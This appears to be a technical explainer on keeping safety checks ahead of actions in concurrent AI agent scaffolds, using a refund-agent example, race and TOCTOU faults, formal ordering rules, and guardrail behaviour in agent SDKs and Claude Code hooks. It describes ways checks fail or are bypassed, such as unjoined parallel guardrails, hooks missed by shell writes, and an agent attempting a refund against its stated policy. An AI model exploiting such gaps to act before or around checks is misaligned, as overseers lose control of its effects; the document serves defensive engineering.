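# Making Safety Checks Finish Before Actions in Concurrent Agent Systems

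## How checks and actions come to run at the same time

An AI agent is a language model that can act through a surrounding program, called the scaffold or harness. It can, for example, look up records, send messages, run commands or move money. Most scaffolds first run checks to decide whether an action may happen. A check can be a classifier, a written rule, a permission lookup or a person clicking a button. Scaffolds also do many things at once to save time. As a result, an action can take effect before its check has finished, after the facts behind the check have changed, or without the check's result ever reaching the code that acts. Designers of operating systems and databases have dealt with such faults since the 1970s, and much of what they learned applies to agents.

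### One step of a scaffold

For example, a customer tells an online shop's support agent that the lamp in order 1042 arrived broken and asks for the $80 back. The scaffold sends the model a request containing the message, the conversation so far and a list of tools, including one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund. The model's reply contains a tool call, which consists of the tool's name, its arguments and an id. Nothing has happened outside the scaffold yet, because the call is only a request to run the tool. The scaffold runs its checks on the call and gets a verdict of allow or deny. If the verdict is allow, the scaffold runs the tool. The tool has an effect, meaning a change outside the scaffold, which in this case is a transfer of money. The scaffold then sends the result to the model in the next request, under the same id.

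*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) defines a step as one request to the model plus the tool runs that follow it, and a turn as everything from the message that starts the work until the scaffold hands back control. A refund might take three steps, in which the agent looks up the order, issues the refund, and writes to the customer.

The refund step has a commit point, the last moment at which the system can still withhold the effect. For the lamp refund, this is when the payment request leaves the scaffold, assuming the payment company offers no way to recall it. If the company held refunds for an hour and accepted cancellations, the commit point would move to the end of that hour. Sending a second request to get the money back doesn't count as withholding the original effect, because it creates a new one.

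### Where concurrency enters

When the operations in a step run one at a time, a check placed before an action finishes before the action starts. Developers give up sequential execution in several places, often while thinking about something other than safety.

Asynchronous tasks are the mildest case. Many scaffolds run on an event loop, a single thread that switches to another task whenever the current one has to wait, for example for a network reply. (A thread is a sequence of instructions that can run alongside others in the same program.) The event loop gives some accidental protection, because if code reads a verdict and acts on it without waiting in between, no other task on the loop can run between those two steps.

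Running tools on separate threads removes the protection that a single-threaded event loop provides. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* for its agent SDK, a kit for building scaffolds, records such a change. Since version 0.8.0, tools written as ordinary synchronous functions run on worker threads instead of the event loop's own thread. A slow tool used to block everything else in the loop, including checks, but now it runs at the same time as them. Version 0.13.0 fixed a race in the code that executes a batch of tool calls.

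The model produces those batches. According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, Claude may by default put several tool calls in one reply, and the API sets no order for running them. Anthropic advises that independent reads are usually safe to run together and that calls with side effects might be better run in sequence. Whoever writes the scaffold decides which calls belong in each group. Some scaffolds start running calls before the reply is complete. In a common approach that Joshi describes, read-only calls start as soon as their arguments are complete, while writes and any calls that need approval wait.

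An agent can also start helper agents, each with its own loop of requests and tool calls. Two helpers can both pick up order 1042, and each can have a valid "allow" decision for an $80 refund.

Checks, too, may run somewhere else. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a builder can attach a hook, which is code that runs when the agent is about to call a tool. The hook can be a web address that receives the event and may return a decision. When several hooks match one event, they run in parallel and finish in no predictable order, so Anthropic tells builders to write hooks that don't rely on each other. The approval and the record it concerns may even have different owners. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tests a workflow that queries an approval service and a ticket service, asks a model to work out the arguments, and only then writes to the ticket system.

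Systems run checks and actions at the same time mainly to reduce latency. If a fraud check takes 400 milliseconds and a turn makes thirty tool calls, waiting for the check each time adds twelve seconds. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023) reported that running independent calls together cut latency by a factor of up to 3.7. Checks are moved out of the agent's path for the same reason. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which describes a model that judges an agent's behaviour, concluded that checking every tool call would make the agent noticeably slower. In its design, a proxy copies the agent's events to the model while the agent keeps working, and the model gives its judgement just before the final reply. This can keep a bad answer from reaching the user, but it cannot reverse a refund that a tool sent twenty seconds earlier.

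*The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that parallel execution works best when the dependencies between calls are explicit and side effects are under control. An action clearly depends on its safety check, but the scaffold enforces that order only if someone writes the dependency into the code.

### Three bad refunds

The times below are invented, though ordinary. In the early refund, the scaffold starts the fraud check and the refund tool together.

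| Time | Fraud check | Refund worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | starts | starts |
| 150 ms | still running | sends the payment request (commit point) |
| 400 ms | verdict: deny | has finished |

This is a race, a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two concurrent steps happens first. Suppose the worker looks for a denial just before it sends the payment. If the payment code takes 500 milliseconds to get ready, the denial arrives in time and the system appears to work. Such faults can therefore pass a test suite for months.

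An interleaving is one possible sequence in which the steps of concurrent processes can occur. Suppose a check has three steps (read the order, score it, record the verdict) and a worker has three (build the request, send it, file the receipt). If each process keeps its own steps in sequence, there are 20 possible interleavings, and the verdict is recorded before the request is sent in only 4 of them. With ten steps in each process, there are 184,756 interleavings. Interleavings are not equally likely, so these counts don't estimate risk, but they show how little the code restricts the sequence of steps.

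Real products have had this kind of fault. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes one in Claude Code that has since been patched. Versions before 1.0.111, when launched in an untrusted directory, could run the project's code before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust it.

In the stale refund case, the check does finish before the action. It runs when the agent looks up the order, and the agent issues the refund in the next step.

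| Time | Agent | Human clerk | Total refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | check reads the order | | $0 |
| 0.4 s | verdict: allow | | $0 |
| 1.2 s | model is composing the refund call | refunds $80 by hand | $80 |
| 2.1 s | sends the payment request (commit point) | | $160 |

In a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault, a check returns a correct verdict, but what it examined changes before the action that relies on it. This can happen without anyone being malicious or careless. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) list some everyday causes in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*: copies of a database lag behind the original, a write can succeed even though its confirmation times out, and other people and programs change the same record.

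In the stale refund above, the check and the refund are two separate operations with a model running between them, so the clerk's refund can land after the check but before the new refund. An atomic operation is one that no other step can interrupt or see half done. If testing the refunded total and recording the new refund formed a single atomic operation, the clerk's refund would land either before or after it.

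The unheard denial is stranger.

| Time | Check thread | Worker thread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | starts | copies the order's status, which shows no objection |
| 400 ms | records the verdict: deny | is preparing the request |
| 450 ms | has finished | consults its copy and sends the payment request (commit point) |

A check can deny an action before it runs and still fail to stop it. A reviewer who sees a denial at 400 milliseconds and a payment at 450 in the log may look for a bug in the check, even though it worked correctly. The worker may have used an old copy of the verdict, the verdict may have sat in a queue that the worker reads only between jobs, or the check may have signalled denial by raising an error in a task whose result nobody collects. On modern hardware, one thread's write may also stay invisible to another unless the two synchronise.

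Some scaffolds offer this behaviour as a documented option. A hook in Anthropic's kit can tell the agent to continue without waiting, but Anthropic says such a hook can't block anything because the agent has already moved on. This makes the option suitable for logging but useless for a check. Claude Code also had a bug similar to the unheard denial. Before version 2.1.208, a tool call could still proceed after the user interrupted the run while a hook was pending.

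### Before, after and neither

The unheard denial shows that "the check came first" needs a better definition than a comparison of timestamps. Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), supplied one that uses no clock. Write a → b for "a happened before b". The relation is the smallest one that satisfies three conditions:

- if a and b are events in the same process and a comes first, then a → b;
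- if a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message, then a → b;
- if a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Lamport writes a → b to mean that event a could have influenced event b. Two distinct events are concurrent when neither a → b nor b → a holds, and the system then has no way to tell which came first. Lamport wrote mainly about separate machines but pointed out that one computer running several processes has similar problems, because some of its events also occur in an unpredictable order.

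Between threads, the "message" can be a lock that one thread releases and another takes, an entry in a queue, or a result that one thread waits for. So for a builder, one event happens before another when the system guarantees that the first comes earlier and that its results are visible to the second. Events that merely happened to run in that order, without the guarantee, do not meet this definition.

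In the early refund, the verdict and the payment request both happened after the scaffold launched the two jobs, but no chain of messages leads from either one to the other, so they are concurrent. They are also concurrent in the unheard denial, despite the 50-millisecond gap in the log. Making the worker wait for the verdict and obey it would fix both cases. It would not fix the stale refund, where the verdict already happened before the payment request. In that case, the clerk's refund changed the fact that the allow depended on, and it was concurrent with the agent's payment request.

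### How long the gap stays open

TOCTOU first became notorious in file systems. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes a privileged Unix program that writes to a file on behalf of an ordinary user. The program makes one system call to check whether that user may write to `/tmp/X`, and a second to open `/tmp/X`. Between the calls, an attacker replaces the file with a link of the same name to the system's password file. The program then opens the password file with its own full privileges. Bishop and Dilger give two conditions for an exploitable flaw. There must be an interval between check and use, and someone must be able, during that interval, to change what the check established. Order 1042 meets both conditions, as customers, clerks, warehouse software and other agents can all write to it.

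Attacks can succeed often even when the gap between a check and an action is short. In *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, Wei and Pu (2005) attacked rpm, a Linux program that installs software. The gap lasted a few milliseconds, about 4% of rpm's running time, but 85% of attacks succeeded on average. This was partly because rpm started new processes during the gap and gave up the processor, which let the attacker's program run. A scaffold lets other tasks run in much the same way whenever it waits for a model or a network.

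Agent scaffolds also have a long gap between check and use. In ordinary code, the two may be adjacent lines that run microseconds apart. After an agent reads an order, the scaffold must send the result to the model and wait while the model processes it, perhaps reasons about it, and writes the next call. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured an average of 1.70 seconds between two such calls in one test environment. Models that reason at length take far longer, and human approval takes longer still. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how an application can store a run that is waiting for approval and resume it later.

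Suppose other parties change a busy order at random moments, on average once every ten minutes. The chance that at least one change lands in a gap of length g is 1 − e^(−λg), where λ is the rate of changes. That is about 1 in 120,000 for a gap of 5 milliseconds, about 1 in 350 for 1.7 seconds, and 63% if a person takes ten minutes to approve the refund. The risk from an attacker is higher than these figures, as rpm showed, because an attacker does not pick moments at random.

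### The decisions a builder faces

Keeping checks ahead of effects comes down to a series of decisions, roughly in this order:

1. What the rule demands: which verdict covers which refund, and how long it remains good.
2. Which checks must finish before work begins, and which can safely run beside it.
3. How a verdict or a stop signal gets from the thread that produces it to the thread that has to obey it.
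4. What a pause or a stop means when several tool calls and helper agents are already under way.
5. How to keep the facts behind an allow true until the write, or make the write itself refuse when they have changed.
6. How to tie an approval to one exact effect, so that a yes to $80 cannot pay out $800, or $80 twice.
7. How long a permission may live on in caches and remote copies after someone has withdrawn it.
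8. Whether to have a program search the design for bad interleavings, and how much of the system to describe to it.
9. How to test that the system as built keeps the required order, when the fault may appear in one run out of many thousands.
10. Which of these protections to rely on for a given effect, since each costs time or effort and a refund needs more of them than a lookup.

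## Stating the check-before-act rule precisely

The check-before-act rule requires an allow verdict before every effect. The verdict must cover that effect, still hold at the commit point and not have been used already. Each of these phrases can be read loosely enough to allow a bad refund. To make them precise, we can start with a version of the rule that is too weak, find a run of the refund agent that obeys it but still goes wrong, and add the condition that rules out that run. A run is the sequence of events in a system, one at a time, including verdicts, payment requests and changes that other people make to the order.

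### Precedence

The weakest useful version is that no refund leaves before a check has allowed it. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, this becomes:

`(¬commit_e) W allow_e`

Here `commit_e` is true at the moment effect e passes its commit point, `allow_e` is true at the moment a check records an allow for e, and ¬ means "not". W is the "weak until", so p W q holds if p stays true until the first moment q is true, or forever if q never is. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a reference page of common rule templates, defines p W q as □p ∨ (p U q), where □ means "always" and U is the strong until, which also requires q to happen eventually. A check needs the weak form because the strong form would require every refund to be allowed eventually, so a correct denial would break the rule.

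The early refund violates the formula at 150 milliseconds, because the scaffold sends the payment request when no allow decision has been recorded. The formula holds if the check denies a refund and the scaffold never sends it.

### Binding

The verdict has to name the exact effect e. If e means only "a refund on order 1042", the check can allow $80, the model can then compose the call with $800, and the formula still holds, because an allow for a refund on order 1042 came first. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* identifies an effect by an id, a target, an operation and a digest, which is a short fingerprint computed from the full contents of the request. An approval for ticket 42 then can't authorise a write to ticket 99, even if both tickets are unchanged and the approval is still live.

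Binding also matters when the check is itself an earlier tool call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a language for "before" rules. One rule requires a shop's agent to identify the customer before it opens an order. If the rule required only that some identification came earlier, a customer could log in and then read a stranger's order, so it also requires the user id from the earlier call to match the order's owner. Another rule restricts refunds to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions and still tried to send a refund to a PayPal account when the customer had paid by credit card. A verdict that covered only the order and the amount would have allowed that refund.

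### Freshness

The stale refund satisfies both precedence and binding, because the check allowed exactly the $80 that the agent later sent. What's missing is that the clerk's refund in between should have closed the way again:

`□(invalid_e → ((¬commit_e) W allow_e))`

Once something invalidates the allow for e, the system must not commit e until there is a new allow. An allow can become invalid because a fact behind the verdict changes, an expiry time passes or an approval is revoked.

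This formula still misses a case. Suppose the clerk's refund comes earlier, after the check has read the order but before it records its verdict. The allow then comes later than the change, so the formula holds, but the customer still gets $160. An allow should therefore count only if its check did all its reading after the change.

Not every change should invalidate the check. If the clerk adds a note that the customer called twice, the order has a new version number but the refund is as safe as before. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) distinguishes a strict version of the requirement from a weaker one. The strict version requires every value used to derive the effect to be unchanged at the commit. The weaker version tests the concrete effect again against current facts and current policy, so the note doesn't block the payment but a refund by the clerk still does. However, it doesn't check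 whether the reasoning that led to the effect still holds. If the model chose a refund because the warehouse had no spare lamp, and a lamp has since arrived, the refund may pass even though the model would now offer a replacement.

One effect can also invalidate the verdict on another. Suppose the shop caps refunds at $100 per customer per day, and two agents each refund $80 on different orders from the same customer. Both verdicts depend on the day's total, which each refund changes. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the term "policy state" for the facts that policies may consult, such as remaining capacity, past actions and approvals. According to the summary in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), *Stateful Governance* requires that each effect be explainable by the policy state immediately before it. The second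 refund fails this requirement because only $20 of the cap remains after the first.

The check is guaranteed to be fresh only up to the commit point. In the design that *AID-Guard* (2026) describes, a revocation that the system orders before the authorising transaction blocks the request. A later revocation prevents further requests but doesn't cancel one already on its way to the provider.

### Single use

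Now let the check be a manager who clicks "approve" for exactly this $80. The scaffold sends the payment request, crashes before saving the result, restarts the step and sends the request again. The approval came first, names the exact refund, and nobody has withdrawn it. A check that relied on the refunded total would have lost its validity with the first payment, but the manager's click doesn't depend on that total. Each commit must therefore use up the allow:

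`□(commit_e → ◯((¬commit_e) W allow_e))`

The symbol ◯ means "from the next moment on". The formula also prevents two helper agents from both paying the same refund when each holds an allow for it, because the first payment uses up both allows.

All this assumes the system can tell that two requests are for the same refund. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) describes a gate that identifies an effect by its run (one cancellable execution of the agent) and a key. The key should stay the same across retries and differ between different effects. If the scaffold makes a fresh key for each attempt, a retry looks like a new refund. If it computes the key from the request's arguments, refunds for two broken $80 lamps on one order get the same key, and the gate refuses the second.

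Khan argues that both mistakes fail safely because the gate never releases one identity twice. This helps little with fresh keys, because the payment company still gets two requests for any refund that needs no human approval. The gate also treats the same key in two runs as two effects, so it doesn't stop a customer who asks in two chats unless a check reads the refunded total.

### Visibility

In the last bad run, the customer receives the correct $80 refund once. As in the early refund, the scaffold starts the fraud check and the payment job together. The check records an allow at 400 milliseconds, and the payment code, which is slow that day, sends its request at 500. This run satisfies every formula so far, but the payment would have gone out at 500 whatever the verdict was, and on a faster day it would have gone out at 150, before the check finished.

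So the allow must happen before the commit in Lamport's sense, through a chain of messages, locks or waits. Equivalently, the allow must come first in every order of events that the system's synchronisation permits, not just in the order the log shows. If the verdict and the payment are concurrent, one of those permitted orders has the payment first.

A missing guarantee of this kind can go unnoticed until the hardware changes. Khan reports that LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, had a durability setting in which a shared thread pool wrote a finished task's results and the next checkpoint in no guaranteed order. After a crash at the same point, one machine reran the task and duplicated its external effects, while another did not.

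Events that invalidate a check need the same treatment, because when one is concurrent with the commit, whether the check is still valid depends on timing. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) requires a guard's decision and the following commit to use the same version of the state. An implementation can run the two with nothing in between, or repeat the check if the version changes before the commit.

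### The whole rule

For every commit of an effect e, there must be one verdict v that meets all of these conditions:

1. Precedence: v is an allow, and a check recorded it before the commit.
2. Binding: v names e exactly.
3. Freshness: nothing that invalidates v occurs between the check's first reading of its facts and the commit.
4. Single use: no other commit of e falls between the recording of v and this commit.
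5. Visibility: the recording of v happens before the commit, in Lamport's sense.

Visibility implies precedence, but precedence is worth stating separately because anyone can test it on an ordinary log.

The rule also requires "one verdict" because separate checks can pass on the strength of different approvals. Suppose a manager approves the refund when the order is at version 7. The order moves to version 8, and a supervisor approves the refund for that version and then withdraws the approval. If a gate checks separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval matches the current version, the manager's approval passes the first check and the supervisor's passes the second, even though no live approval covers version 8. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* constructs the same case with tickets and fixes it by requiring all the evidence to belong to a single justification.

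### Safety, liveness and monitors

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties to be proved about a concurrent program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made these definitions exact. Here, a run σ is an infinite sequence of states, a property P is the set of runs that satisfy it, and σᵢ is the first i states of σ.

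- P is a safety property if, whenever σ is not in P, there is an i such that σᵢ followed by any continuation at all is still not in P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that puts the whole run in P.

A safety violation occurs at an identifiable point and nothing later can repair it, whereas a liveness property can always still be satisfied later. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For the strong until, the safety property is "no payment before an allow" and the liveness property is "an allow eventually comes". The weak until keeps only the safety property.

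All five parts of the check-before-act rule are safety properties. The bad thing is always a commit, and once a payment request has left without a valid verdict, no later event changes that. (For visibility, the run has to include the messages and waits from which one can work out happens-before.)

This makes the rule enforceable while the agent runs. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor observes only the current run, has no information about the future, and must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that it can therefore enforce only safety properties.

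He described these monitors as automata. The one for a single refund has two states, shut and open, and starts shut. It opens when a check that read its facts after the latest change returns an allow. An invalidating event or a commit shuts it. In the shut state the automaton has no transition for a commit, so the monitor withholds the payment. Monitors of this type can also be combined, so a fraud monitor and a permissions monitor running together enforce both rules.

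Some safety properties still can't be enforced, because the monitor must be able to prevent the step that breaks the rule. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks, failures and changes to permissions. In one of the paper's examples, no login may occur within three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed. Another example requires a delivery within three time units after each request. A monitor can't enforce this rule because it can't hold back the tick that breaks the deadline.

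For the same reason, a gate can enforce "no refund on an approval older than ten minutes" but not "every refund request gets an answer within ten minutes". A rule's wording also determines which actions the gate must control. A gate that controls only the agent's payments can enforce "the agent must not pay after a clerk's refund has invalidated the verdict". To enforce "no clerk may issue a refund while the agent's is pending", clerks' refunds must pass through the gate as well.

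The gate for refunds must therefore withhold every payment request, whatever path it takes. It must observe verdicts, its own releases, the clock and every event that can invalidate a verdict, and detect any such event before it releases the payment. The agent must not be able to write to the gate's records.

Complete mediation requires every path to an effect to pass through the gate, and this condition is easy to violate by accident. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep in its code. If a developer forgets to route a payment tool through the gate, the tool makes payments unchecked. Khan ran agents inside a restricted network where the gate was the only reachable address, so a forgotten tool failed on its first outside connection. The developer then sees a broken tool instead of an unauthorised payment. Effects that travel through shared files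 or memory need a separate restriction.

### Four clauses for pause and stop controls

Agent frameworks advertise these guarantees under more familiar names, such as approval, cancel and timeout. Khan derived four safety clauses from what those controls' names and documentation imply, and found that none of six widely used frameworks satisfied all four. Khan judges each clause at the commit point.

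| Clause | Control | Requirement | Part of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | approval | while a run is paused for a decision, none of its gated effects goes ahead | precedence |
| B2 | rejection | a rejected effect never executes | precedence, made permanent |
| B3 | resume | each logical effect executes at most once | single use |
| B4 | cancel or timeout | no further effect of the run lands after the caller observes the stop | freshness and visibility |

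Read literally, B1 is stricter than precedence as stated above, because it would make an approved refund wait while an unrelated e-mail in the same run awaits its own decision. Khan's gate follows precedence and holds each effect only until its own verdict. B2 is also stricter than the rule, which permits a new allow after a denial. In Khan's gate, a later approval doesn't revive a rejected effect.

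Under B4, a stop invalidates every allow that the run still holds, and the invalidation must reach the gate before the caller is told that the run has stopped. Khan's gate refuses anything that a tool submits after a cancellation. But once the gate releases a payment, the tool itself sends it, and a stop can arrive after the release but before the payment is sent. To meet B4 exactly, the scaffold would have to delay its "stopped" message until no released effect was still on its way to the commit point.

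The four clauses don't cover the stale refund, because Khan excludes the freshness of facts from the contract. A framework could satisfy all four and still pay the customer $160.

### What the rule leaves out

A scaffold that never sends a payment satisfies all five parts of the rule and all four of Khan's clauses. In a similar example from Schneider, a monitor stops a seller from doing anything except serving a customer who has paid, but the seller can still remain idle. A monitor that works by withholding actions cannot make someone review a refund. Khan therefore leaves out liveness, which depends on the approver and the framework.

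The customer with the broken lamp may wait indefinitely because the fraud service is down or the manager is on holiday. A deadline helps a little. Khan tested a separate program that sends a rejection when an effect has been held too long, which was half a second in the test. The rejection stood even when a valid approval arrived afterwards. This replaces silent waiting with a visible refusal, but the customer still has no money. If the deadline program crashes, the effect stays on hold.

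Builders therefore have to measure whether agents still get useful work done. Kamath and colleagues tested this on simulated retail and airline service tasks. With their rules enforced, the share of tasks completed rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. A task counted as completed only if the agent also obeyed the policy, so unrestricted agents lost points for violations that enforcement prevents. Even so, the result suggests that refusals need not prevent much useful work when the agent can correct its call.

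To apply the rule, a builder needs five entries for each tool. The left column below is the same for every tool, and the refund and e-mail columns are examples.

| Entry | Refund tool | E-mail tool |
|---|---|---|
| Effect, with every detail the verdict must name | $80 to the card that paid for order 1042, for this lamp | this text and these attachments, to this address |
| Commit point | the payment request leaves the scaffold | the mail server accepts the message |
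| Facts the verdict depends on | amount paid, amount already refunded, daily total, fraud score, manager's approval | the customer's current address, whether the refund went through |
| Who can change them | customer, clerks, other agents, fraud team, manager | customer, clerks, the refund tool |
| What to do when no verdict comes | hold for ten minutes, then deny and pass the case to a clerk | hold until the end of the day, then discard and log it |

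## Choosing which checks must finish before work begins

Under the check-before-act rule, a verdict must arrive by the commit point, but the rule doesn't specify when the check should start or how much the agent may do in the meantime. Waiting for every check before doing anything makes an agent slow, but an agent that waits for none will eventually produce the early refund. Users and maintainers of OpenAI's Agents SDK worked through this choice in public during 2025.

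### Input guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK

An input guardrail in this SDK is a function that checks the user's message, often by running a small, cheap model on it. If the function rejects the message, it sets a flag called a tripwire, and the SDK raises an exception, an error that normally ends the run. The SDK started the guardrail and the agent's first step together, so the agent could start work on a message that the guardrail then rejected, which a developer could easily overlook.

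In version 0.0.7, a user called rach noticed that an agent could start work before its input guardrail had finished. *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* (rach, 2025) gives the example of an agent with file tools and a guardrail against deleting files. The agent could delete a file while the guardrail was still running. The pull request (a proposed code change), number 394, would have made the agent wait. A maintainer closed it three days later, on 1 April, because the behaviour was intended and documented. Anyone who wanted the check to finish first could run it in their own code and start the agent only if it passed. When rach asked why the agent didn't wait, the maintainer said the design reduced latency, since the agent has already made progress by the time the guardrail passes.

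The argument about speed is reasonable, because most messages pass and starting early nearly always helps. The workaround takes a few lines, but only developers who know about the behaviour will write it, and rach was surprised to discover that behaviour.

Issue 889 also reported that a file search ran although the tripwire had fired. In issue 991, *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, adeelmc listed steps to reproduce the problem in version 0.1.0. The guardrail raised its exception correctly, but OpenAI's traces showed tools running afterwards. The agent was therefore still acting on the rejected message after the calling program had received the exception.

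In October 2025, pull request 1986 added the parameter `run_in_parallel`, which defaults to true. When a developer sets it to false, the guardrail finishes before the agent starts. RVV-karma, who documented the parameter in a separate pull request, listed preventing race conditions as one reason to choose blocking.

In a draft of that change, a reviewer found that the SDK's streaming path, which sends events to the caller as they occur, recorded a denial and then started the turn anyway. An exception stops the turn by exiting the function before the line that starts it, but a recorded denial has no effect until other code reads it. The streaming path and the path that returns a finished result therefore each need their own test with a check that denies.

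Guardrails still run in parallel with the agent by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, which documents the JavaScript version, warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools when a guardrail triggers, and recommends blocking guardrails to developers who put safety and cost ahead of latency. The Python documentation, also titled *Guardrails*, gives the same default and a similar warning. OpenAI's more general guide uses a blocking guardrail as its example and suggests parallel ones where latency matters more than avoiding "speculative work". That phrase is a little too mild, because an agent with a refund tool could issue a refund before the check finishes.

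### Where the agent waits

Suppose the support agent's model needs 900 milliseconds to read the customer's message and compose the refund call, which we can call planning. A fraud check on the message takes 400 milliseconds. There are at least four ways to arrange the two:

- With a blocking check, planning starts after the check has allowed the message.
- With an unjoined parallel check, both start together, and the payment leaves as soon as planning ends.
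- With a joined parallel check, both start together, and the payment waits for planning and the verdict. (To join a concurrent task is to wait, at a chosen point in the code, until it has finished.)
- With a check attached to the tool, the check starts once the model has composed the call, and it examines the call itself.

If planning takes p and the check takes c, and the check allows the refund, the payment request leaves at these times:

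| Arrangement | Formula | Check of 400 ms | Check of 1,500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| blocking | p + c | 1,300 ms | 2,400 ms |
| parallel, unjoined | p | 900 ms | 900 ms, which is 600 ms before the verdict |
| parallel, joined | max(p, c) | 900 ms | 1,500 ms |
| attached to the tool | p + c | 1,300 ms | 2,400 ms |

With the fast check, the joined and unjoined versions look identical from outside, but only the joined one meets the visibility condition. With the slow check, the joined version takes 600 milliseconds longer than the unjoined one and 900 milliseconds less than the blocking one. In general, joining saves the shorter of p and c compared with blocking, and it takes longer than not joining only when the check is slower than planning.

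Real checks vary in speed. Suppose this one takes 400 milliseconds nine times in ten and 1,500 otherwise. The average payment then leaves at 1,410 milliseconds with blocking, 960 with a join and 900 with neither. Dropping the join saves 60 milliseconds on average, but one payment in ten leaves before its check finishes. Those payments may not be random. If long messages take longer to check, a fraudster can paste in several pages of text to delay the check until after the payment has left.

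The code for a join is short:

```
check = start(fraud_check(message))
call  = ask_model(message)        # runs while the check runs
if wait_for(check) == "allow":
    send_refund(call)
```

The code calls `send_refund` only after waiting for the check, and only if the check returned an allow. If the code instead blocked the refund only on a deny, any unexpected result would let the payment through.

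Pydantic AI, a Python framework for agents, ships a joined check. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* explains that setting `parallel=True` starts the guard alongside the model request, but the guard holds that request until it decides, and no tool that the framework runs can start before then. Even nested tool calls wait, including in modes that start them while the model is still writing. If the guard blocks the message, none of these tools run. So "parallel" guarantees different things in the two kits, and a builder can't tell from the option's name which guarantee applies.

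With a joined check, any planning the model did before the guard denied a message is wasted but still has to be paid for. If the guard denies one message in a hundred, about one planning request in a hundred is wasted, which is usually cheap. Pydantic recommends running fast local checks, such as a keyword lookup, before the model request, since they add hardly any delay.

A builder can also move the join, the point where the agent waits for the check to finish. Pydantic puts it before the first tool call of any kind. Suppose the agent plans for 900 milliseconds, looks up the order in 300, and then takes another 900 to compose the refund. These steps take 2,100 milliseconds in total, so a 1,500-millisecond check running alongside them adds no delay if the join comes just before the payment. If the join comes before the lookup, the payment isn't sent until 2,700 milliseconds. The later join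 is safe only if the lookup is harmless, because the lookup runs before the check finishes.

### Checks beside the tool

Attaching the check to the tool takes as long as blocking, but it lets the check inspect the amount, the card and the order number. These details aren't available to a check on the customer's message, because the model hasn't written the tool call yet. Even if the code correctly waits for the message check to finish, an "allow" result for the message doesn't satisfy the binding condition for a particular $80 transaction.

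Input guardrails also leave gaps when several agents share the work. In OpenAI's SDK, they run only for the first agent in the chain. If a front-desk agent hands the conversation to a refund specialist, the specialist's own input guardrail doesn't run. OpenAI therefore advises builders to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

The two kinds of check combine well. A 20-millisecond check of the amount and card can start at 900 milliseconds, when the call is ready, and finish while the 1,500-millisecond fraud check is still running. The payment still goes out at 1,500 milliseconds, after both checks have finished.

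Checks attached to individual tools can leave other tools unguarded. OpenAI's tool guardrails cover function tools that the developer defines. They don't cover tools that run on OpenAI's servers, such as web search and file search, or built-in tools for shell commands and file patches, although the SDK can separately pause sensitive calls for a person's approval. Issue 889 involved file search, so a blocking input guardrail would have stopped the call but a tool guardrail would not. In Pydantic AI, a developer can list the tools to guard by name, and a typo such as `send_monye` leaves the real payment tool unguarded. The framework warns about names that match no tool, but only after a successful run, when the agent may already have sent money.

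Claude Code's hooks are another form of check beside the tool. A hook registered for the `PreToolUse` event runs before the call and can return allow, deny, ask or defer. "Ask" lets a person decide, and "defer" ends the turn so that the application can resume the call later. By default, the agent waits for the hook's result. A hook with asynchronous output can't block the call, so making a slow guard asynchronous to speed up the agent removes its protection. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains that returning an empty object doesn't approve the call, which goes on to the normal permission rules.

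Running hooks in parallel saves time while still making every check finish before the call is allowed. When several hooks run on one call, the most restrictive result applies, in the order deny, defer, ask, allow. A call is allowed only after every hook has returned, so checks of 100, 250 and 400 milliseconds delay it by about 400 milliseconds instead of the 750 they would take in sequence. It makes sense to try this before letting the agent act while checks are still running.

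Hooks can also miss some actions. In Anthropic's example, a hook stops Claude from editing `.env`, a file that often holds passwords. The hook matches only the two tools for writing and editing files, so it doesn't run when Claude writes the same file with a shell command. For that case, Anthropic points builders to the sandbox, which restricts what a command can reach.

### What may happen before the join

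If the system waits for its safety checks (a join) just before the step that has an effect, it keeps most of the speed of running concurrently and still ensures that the checks finish first. This works only if no earlier step has an effect, and several ordinary operations do have one.

If a message to another company's model contains information that company shouldn't receive, such as card numbers, the check that removes it must finish before the message is sent. Pydantic AI does not allow prompts to be rewritten in parallel mode, because the model call has already begun with the original text.

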